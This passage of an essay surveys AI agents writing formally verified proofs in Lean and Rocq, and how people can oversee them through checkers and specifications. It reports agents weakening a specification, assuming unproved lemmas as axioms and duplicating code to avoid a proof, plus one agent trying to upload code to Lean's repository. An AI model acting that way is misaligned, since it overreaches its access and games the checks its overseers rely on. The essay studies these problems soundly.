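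He then had Claude write a checker called con-leche and prove that it was consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that for everything con-leche accepts, set theory contains a matching collection of objects, known as a model, in which the accepted theorems are true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent. Breitner supervised the work closely, and Lean included the checker in its October 2026 release. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

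The proof about con-leche is a Lean proof that the official kernel checked. This is somewhat circular, but someone who distrusts the official kernel has to rely on it only for this one proof, which experts can examine at length, and not for every proof that anyone submits. As with any verified program, they also have to read the statement of con-leche's theorem, including its definition of a model.

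Another weak point is the Lean compiler, which turns con-leche into a program that a computer can run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A mistake in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also appear in Rust's, so a proof that passes both versions is fairly safe from this kind of error. Lean now includes con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a user can run them all with the command `lake check --paranoid`.

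These checkers also depend on Lean's logic being consistent, but there is older evidence for that. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory closely related to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. An inconsistency in Lean's logic would therefore probably cause problems far beyond Lean.

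Project size is a more practical problem. In October, de Moura wrote that the current way of running external checkers did not scale to the largest projects. One repository already had more than 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of over a billion. He wants a more compact format for exporting proofs and checkers that can skip whatever hasn't changed since the last run.

A month later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Breitner recounts that con-leche was one of the tools people used as they rushed to check it. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a scale for grading audits of Lean proofs, cites an independent audit of all 175,187 modules in the code. The auditors ran the proof through a kernel again and separately examined the theorem's statement.

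## Arguments about oversight and about whether the human part will last

Auditors who accept 17 million lines of Lean after rerunning a kernel and examining the theorem's statement are relying on an argument that people also apply to software. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, puts it this way: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

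1. Checking a finished proof is much cheaper than finding one.
2. The checker's verdict does not depend on trusting whoever wrote the proof.
3. People can judge the trusted base, which is much smaller than the work it supports.

If all three are true, people can oversee work they can't read, because they need to judge only the trusted base.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that checking a proof takes less work than finding one. Agents took eleven days to write the Fermat proof, which compiles in under six hours. Agents also throw away most of what they write, and a checker never has to process the discarded parts. In a translation project by the company Theorem, models wrote about seven million lines of Rocq proofs, but the published version has about 505,000.

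Checking can still require a bigger computer than an ordinary reader has. *ProofVMM* describes a calculation of 17,926 steps that passed Lean's kernel in two and a half minutes. The cloud machine then ran out of memory while saving the result, so *ProofVMM* gives the calculation a lower grade on its scale. A reader without a bigger machine would have to rely on someone else's check.

The procedure around the checker determines whether its verdict is independent of the proof's author. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a strict procedure for proofs about Rust programs, under which the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The agent may fill in only the proof. The theorem's statement and the generated code around it must match the original byte for byte, and the proof may rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Every accepted proof is then checked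 again in a fresh copy of the project.

Oversight matters a great deal when an agent works under loose constraints. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had an agent write and verify a small SAT solver in Rocq. (A SAT solver checks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.) The agent altered his specification and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements separate from the long proofs so that changes to the statements stand out, though he admits he didn't do this himself.

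De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that a company that supplies both the AI and the checker has a conflict of interest. He wants an open-source checker that no single vendor controls. He created Lean, so he has an interest too, but anyone can write another checker for Lean proofs. In an October interview with Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, he said that a third verified checker was coming.

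The premise about people is the weakest. Half of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong, and the Python programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment spotted wrong postconditions only about half the time. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the trusted base is often still huge. Even the proofs about the 123 libraries depend on models of a processor and of Linux. A mistake in either model could undermine a theorem about every possible input, whereas an engineer can test a bug report by trying the one input it concerns.

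Keles also thinks that people used to trust verified software partly for social reasons. Verification took experts years, so they had reputations to lose if they proved something trivial. Other researchers reviewed projects like CompCert and seL4 and built on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can handle in the old way. OpenAI's 722 papers also gave reviewers in mathematics more than they could handle.

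Even someone who reads the trusted base perfectly can miss things people care about. Spiwack's specification determined which answers the solver should give but not how it should find them. The agent would make an algorithm worse to make a proof easier, so Spiwack still had to read the generated code carefully. A theorem can also be correct but irrelevant. In one project that *ProofVMM* examined, the main claim didn't depend on the only proved result.

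### One specification for a whole class of tasks

If every new program needs its own specification, the reading grows with the number of programs. Theorem's *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, is an attempt to avoid this. Models translated all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook, into Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. Nobody wrote a specification for any individual statement. A program called rocq-dove generated them all:

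1. rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and writes the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy.
2. An agent translates the source into Lean.
3. Another program converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same system.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two versions are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the required theorem, and that it makes no unsupported assumptions.

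People review the generator once and can then use it for any number of translations. The hard part is defining "equivalent". Two types of data are usually called equivalent if there are functions between them, one in each direction, that undo each other. For example, a type with the values `yes` and `no` is equivalent to one with the values `true` and `false`.

This definition fails for theorems, because it makes any two true statements equivalent. "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. For instance, the translation of an equation must be an equation between the translations of its two sides.

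The grader has to close another loophole. If the source assumes that the real numbers exist without defining them, an agent could define them as an empty collection and keep the assumption that they aren't empty. It could then use that contradiction to prove any translation correct. Missing such a loophole is worse in a generator than in a single specification, because the mistake could let through bad translations of every codebase.

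The models translated 1,237 of the statements (97%) without help. Six very hard statements were blocking the other 33, so people solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years, which makes the models' version about 350 times faster. That figure is probably too high, because the estimate for the proofs, which is most of the total, uses the pace of older projects such as seL4 and CompCert, where people had to prove much more than the accuracy of a translation. The 15 hours also leave out the time spent building rocq-dove and the agents' harness.

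Theorem describes the human oversight as constant, however much the models produce. In general, the human effort is:

```text
effort = G + r × n

G   building and reviewing the generator
r   average human help per task
n   number of tasks
```

The effort is constant only if `r` is zero. In this project `r` was about 42 seconds per statement, which is tiny, but it might be larger for harder material. Theorem rated 93% of the shortest statements as easy for the models, and none of the statements with 20 or more new lines. The claim of constant effort is more convincing for deciding what counts as correct, because that took no additional work per statement. So far Theorem has reported this for only one textbook.

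### Where nothing fixes the meaning

The generator works because the Rocq source already determines what the Lean version should mean. Fuzz tests served the same purpose for the 123 libraries, as did CompCert's old definitions for the port to Lean. A published standard can also help. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's library project also used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the standard RFC 1950. Such standards are written in English, so a person or a model must first turn them into formal statements.

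De Moura describes a zlib theorem that avoids this step. An agent rewrote the library in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. Nobody needs to read the standard to understand this theorem. But it would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The Lean version had also passed zlib's existing tests, which presumably rule this out.

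The source of a translation can also be wrong, and a faithful translation keeps every bug in it. For example, a perfect Rocq translation of CLEVER's palindrome specification would still accept a program that always returns false.

New software often has no such object. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this a "specification inversion": to prove a system fully correct, people need a complete and flawless specification, which messy real-world systems don't have. This is a good objection to claims of full correctness, but partial specifications, such as those for the 123 libraries, are still useful.

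Theorem replies that much of the work on a large codebase transforms existing features, so the new specification follows from the old one. This is true of making a program faster, but less so of adding refunds to a shop's software, because the old code doesn't determine which customers should get their money back.

De Moura suggests that a person and an AI write a slow, obviously correct program to serve as the specification. The AI then writes a fast program and proves the two equivalent. For Spiwack's SAT solver, the slow program could try every combination of true and false. A programmer can read such a program more easily than a logical formula, and can also run it. But somebody still has to know what the program is for. Keles doubts that this is possible for every part of a system. A database has a fairly clean mathematical description, but whether a user interface is right depends on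 guidelines, user demands and taste.

### When AI writes the specification too

If an agent writes the specification, someone has to check it. They could check it against a second formal specification, but then someone would have to check the second. The regress ends only when a person compares something with what they wanted. People have proposed several ways to make that comparison easier or to remove mistakes beforehand.

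One is to prove facts that the person expects to be true. F*'s *Getting Started* describes an agent that wrote a function `rev` to reverse a list and proved that reversing a list twice gives the original. It took 43 lines and cost $0.33. But the same theorem would be true if `rev` returned every list unchanged. In Lean's notation, these are some facts that could be proved about `rev`:

```lean
rev (rev l) = l                 -- true if rev changes nothing
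rev [1, 2, 3] = [3, 2, 1]       -- true if rev reverses only lists of three
rev [x] = [x]
rev (a ++ b) = rev b ++ rev a   -- with the line above, true only of reversal
```

The last two facts determine the function completely. Any nonempty list is its first item followed by the rest, so `rev` has to reverse the rest and put the first item at the end. For the empty list, the last fact requires the result to equal itself joined to itself, so it must be empty. The agent had proved both facts on the way to the theorem it was given. Its helper results were therefore better evidence that `rev` reverses lists than the theorem the user requested.

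Anyone can judge the example with 1, 2 and 3, though it covers only one case. Readers need some mathematics to see why the general facts, which cover every list, are enough. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* proposes "small proof-oriented tests", or SPOTs, for confirming that a specification matches what someone intended.

Testing a statement before trying to prove it also helps. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents AEGIS, which turns programming-contest problems into verification tasks. An agent writes each theorem, and a tool can search for counterexamples before the proof attempt begins. AEGIS also runs each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs to catch translation mistakes.

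Independent versions of a statement can reveal that one is true but too weak, as they did with CLEVER, because the stronger version won't follow from the weaker one. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, uses a second agent to check that the Lean statement matches the paper's. In its demonstration, a paper includes the false lemma that x² ≥ x for every real number x. One agent refutes a Lean version with x = ½, and another then confirms that the Lean version is the printed claim and no stronger. This second check guards against a Lean version that is too strong, and so easier to refute, whereas the usual danger is one that is too weak and so easier to prove.

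However, two agents that run on the same model may misread a request in the same way. If the request is ambiguous, as 13 of CLEVER's exercises were, a second version may only show that there are two reasonable readings, and then the person who made the request has to choose between them.

The F* developers therefore also try to organise the human review. They recommend three things:

- A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the agent's work. For `rev`, it is the fixed statement of the theorem, so the checker can apply it automatically.
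- A template shows the agent what a good solution looks like. Existing proofs in the same project often serve this purpose.
- An audit covers whatever the rubric missed. The reviewer might check whether the agent changed any definitions, or whether `rev` really turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1].

They used this method for a change that took 253 commits and affected hundreds of files. The rubric was the set of detailed types that experts had written for the functions. The audit included measuring the speed of the generated C code, which the types didn't cover. This shows that a good rubric can control a great deal of agent-written code, but it doesn't end the regress, because people wrote the specification here.

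### Proofs about a program and trust in the AI that wrote it

A correctness proof covers only the finished program, so it is not evidence that the agent that wrote the program is safe. One of the agents that built Radix tried to upload code to Lean's repository, which no theorem about Radix could have prevented.

A hostile author could also do damage in ways the specification doesn't cover. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time depends on the secret key, so that an attacker can learn the key by timing the library. A theorem that the library encrypts correctly would not rule this out unless the specification also covered timing. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is fair if the statement is fixed and complete, but an agent can exploit whatever the statement leaves out.

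*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed using proofs to make AI systems themselves safe. The approach requires a model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about it.

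Verified software has since provided small examples of that difficulty. For instance, Rinard's model of the processor left out a macOS rule that his compiler then broke. If a model of one computer can leave out something that important, a model of a hospital or a city will leave out far more.

More recent writers also disagree about the specification. Miranda thinks most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically. Keles thinks no uniform notion of correctness exists for the parts of software closest to users. But Miranda's claim is about what is possible in principle, and a safety proof needs a specification that somebody has written.

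A more modest option is to verify the barriers around an AI. De Moura mentions that Amazon's cloud business has used Lean to verify Cedar, which decides whether a user or program has permission to do something. If an agent can act only through software like this, a proof about the software limits what the agent can do, whatever its intentions. How well the limits work still depends on which permissions people grant, and the proof doesn't cover ways around the barrier.

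### Whether people will keep their part

Miranda expects that choosing what to ask will be the part people can't hand over, though he is not certain. He suspects that knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one". But a model could learn to predict what people want without being a person. De Moura instead asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. If the rules don't settle whether to count a ballot with a doubtful signature, even a model that could perfectly predict what voters would prefer would have no authority to decide. This is a good reason to expect people to keep making such decisions, but not necessarily to keep writing them in Lean.

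Syme tests how much of that work can be automated, and Lean Squad's agents both chose specifications and proved them. The best argument for this approach is that existing software contains a lot of evidence of what its developers wanted, such as tests, comments and documentation, and agents can read all of it. Lean Squad's agents found bugs in a drone's control software, which suggests that their guesses about what developers wanted are often good enough to be useful.

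*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize the code of another Anthropic tool and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that this is an excellent way to find bugs but object that it doesn't show the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Both points seem right. Even a mediocre specification can help find a real bug, but a claim that no bugs of some kind remain is only as reliable as the specification.

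Xu and Odersky expect people's role in the proof work to shrink. In late 2025, they found that people supervising agents still needed to know the proof assistant, but they thought this need might lessen as models improved. Eventually, they suggest, a mathematician might state a theorem in ordinary language, sketch the proof, and receive a machine-checked version. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann likewise found it easy to imagine that expert guidance would become unnecessary within a few years.

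Events since then mostly support them. SiliconANGLE reports that mathematicians had expected the formalization of Wiles's proof to take several years, and agents did it in eleven days. In the CompCert port, automatic tools left 471 of the 4,908 proof obligations unfinished. Wang and colleagues report that agents completed all 471 and that the expert supplied no technical proof solutions. But in both projects people had settled the mathematics or the definitions long before, so neither is much of a test of whether agents can turn a new idea into the right definitions.

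Paraskevopoulou argues that judging, guiding and debugging AI-written proofs takes expertise that is hard to acquire without writing proofs by hand. In her own project, for example, she caught the gap in the agent's main theorem, and she had helped write the proof on which it was modelled. If agents do all the practice exercises, fewer people may learn to notice such problems.

Spiwack's experience suggests that even experts can lose track of their own projects. He has a doctorate in the field, but his agent produced a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he didn't understand. When a proof took a long time, he couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised. People who work by hand in a badly designed project feel the pain of it and learn from that pain what to fix. With an agent, the bad design still causes problems, but "the pain is missing", and Spiwack doesn't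 know what could replace it.

De Moura is more optimistic. He expects engineers to spend more time on specifications and design, and he thinks AI can explain formal specifications in plain language to people who aren't experts. But English explanations didn't help overall in the experiment with Python programmers, which is a reason for caution.

Spiwack also doubts that writing specifications will replace programming. The condition at the centre of his solver was about 50 lines long, and he got it wrong several times. The agent wrote the program and its proof much faster than he could have, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program himself without a proof. He thinks engineers will need to know how to write specifications as well as programs. He bases this on one small project, and he discloses that his company sells this kind of expertise.

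Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, gives a different reason to think people will remain involved. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman accepts that theorems checked in Lean are true but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman argues that mathematicians know a result only after they have studied it and convinced themselves. They gain understanding by trying to find something wrong with a claim, and a certificate can't do that for them. Better checkers and specifications would not answer this objection. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each of the 722 papers, which is probably less than a mathematician would need to study most of them. Mathematicians may therefore never study many of those results in the way Friedman describes.

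These views lead to different predictions:

| View | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Miranda | People go on choosing what to prove and approving the formal version | Teams stop approving statements and make no more mistakes than before |
| Syme | Agents write most specifications for existing software | Agents' specifications keep missing serious bugs that people's specifications catch |
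| Xu and Odersky | On tasks of the same difficulty, people step in less with each new generation of models | The rate of intervention stays level |
| Paraskevopoulou | Supervisors who never wrote proofs by hand miss more mistakes | They do as well as those who did |
| De Moura | Engineers write more specifications and less code | Programming by hand remains faster for most software |
| Spiwack | Engineers still have to read the code that agents write | Specifications come to cover speed and design as well as results |
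| Friedman | Mathematicians keep studying proofs that a machine has already checked | They routinely build on checked results that nobody has studied |

Researchers could test Paraskevopoulou's prediction now by hiding weakened statements in finished proofs and asking both kinds of supervisor to find them. Most of the experts who have reported on supervising agents learned to write proofs before agents could do it for them. Without such an experiment, a shortage of people with that training might not become visible until these experts retire.
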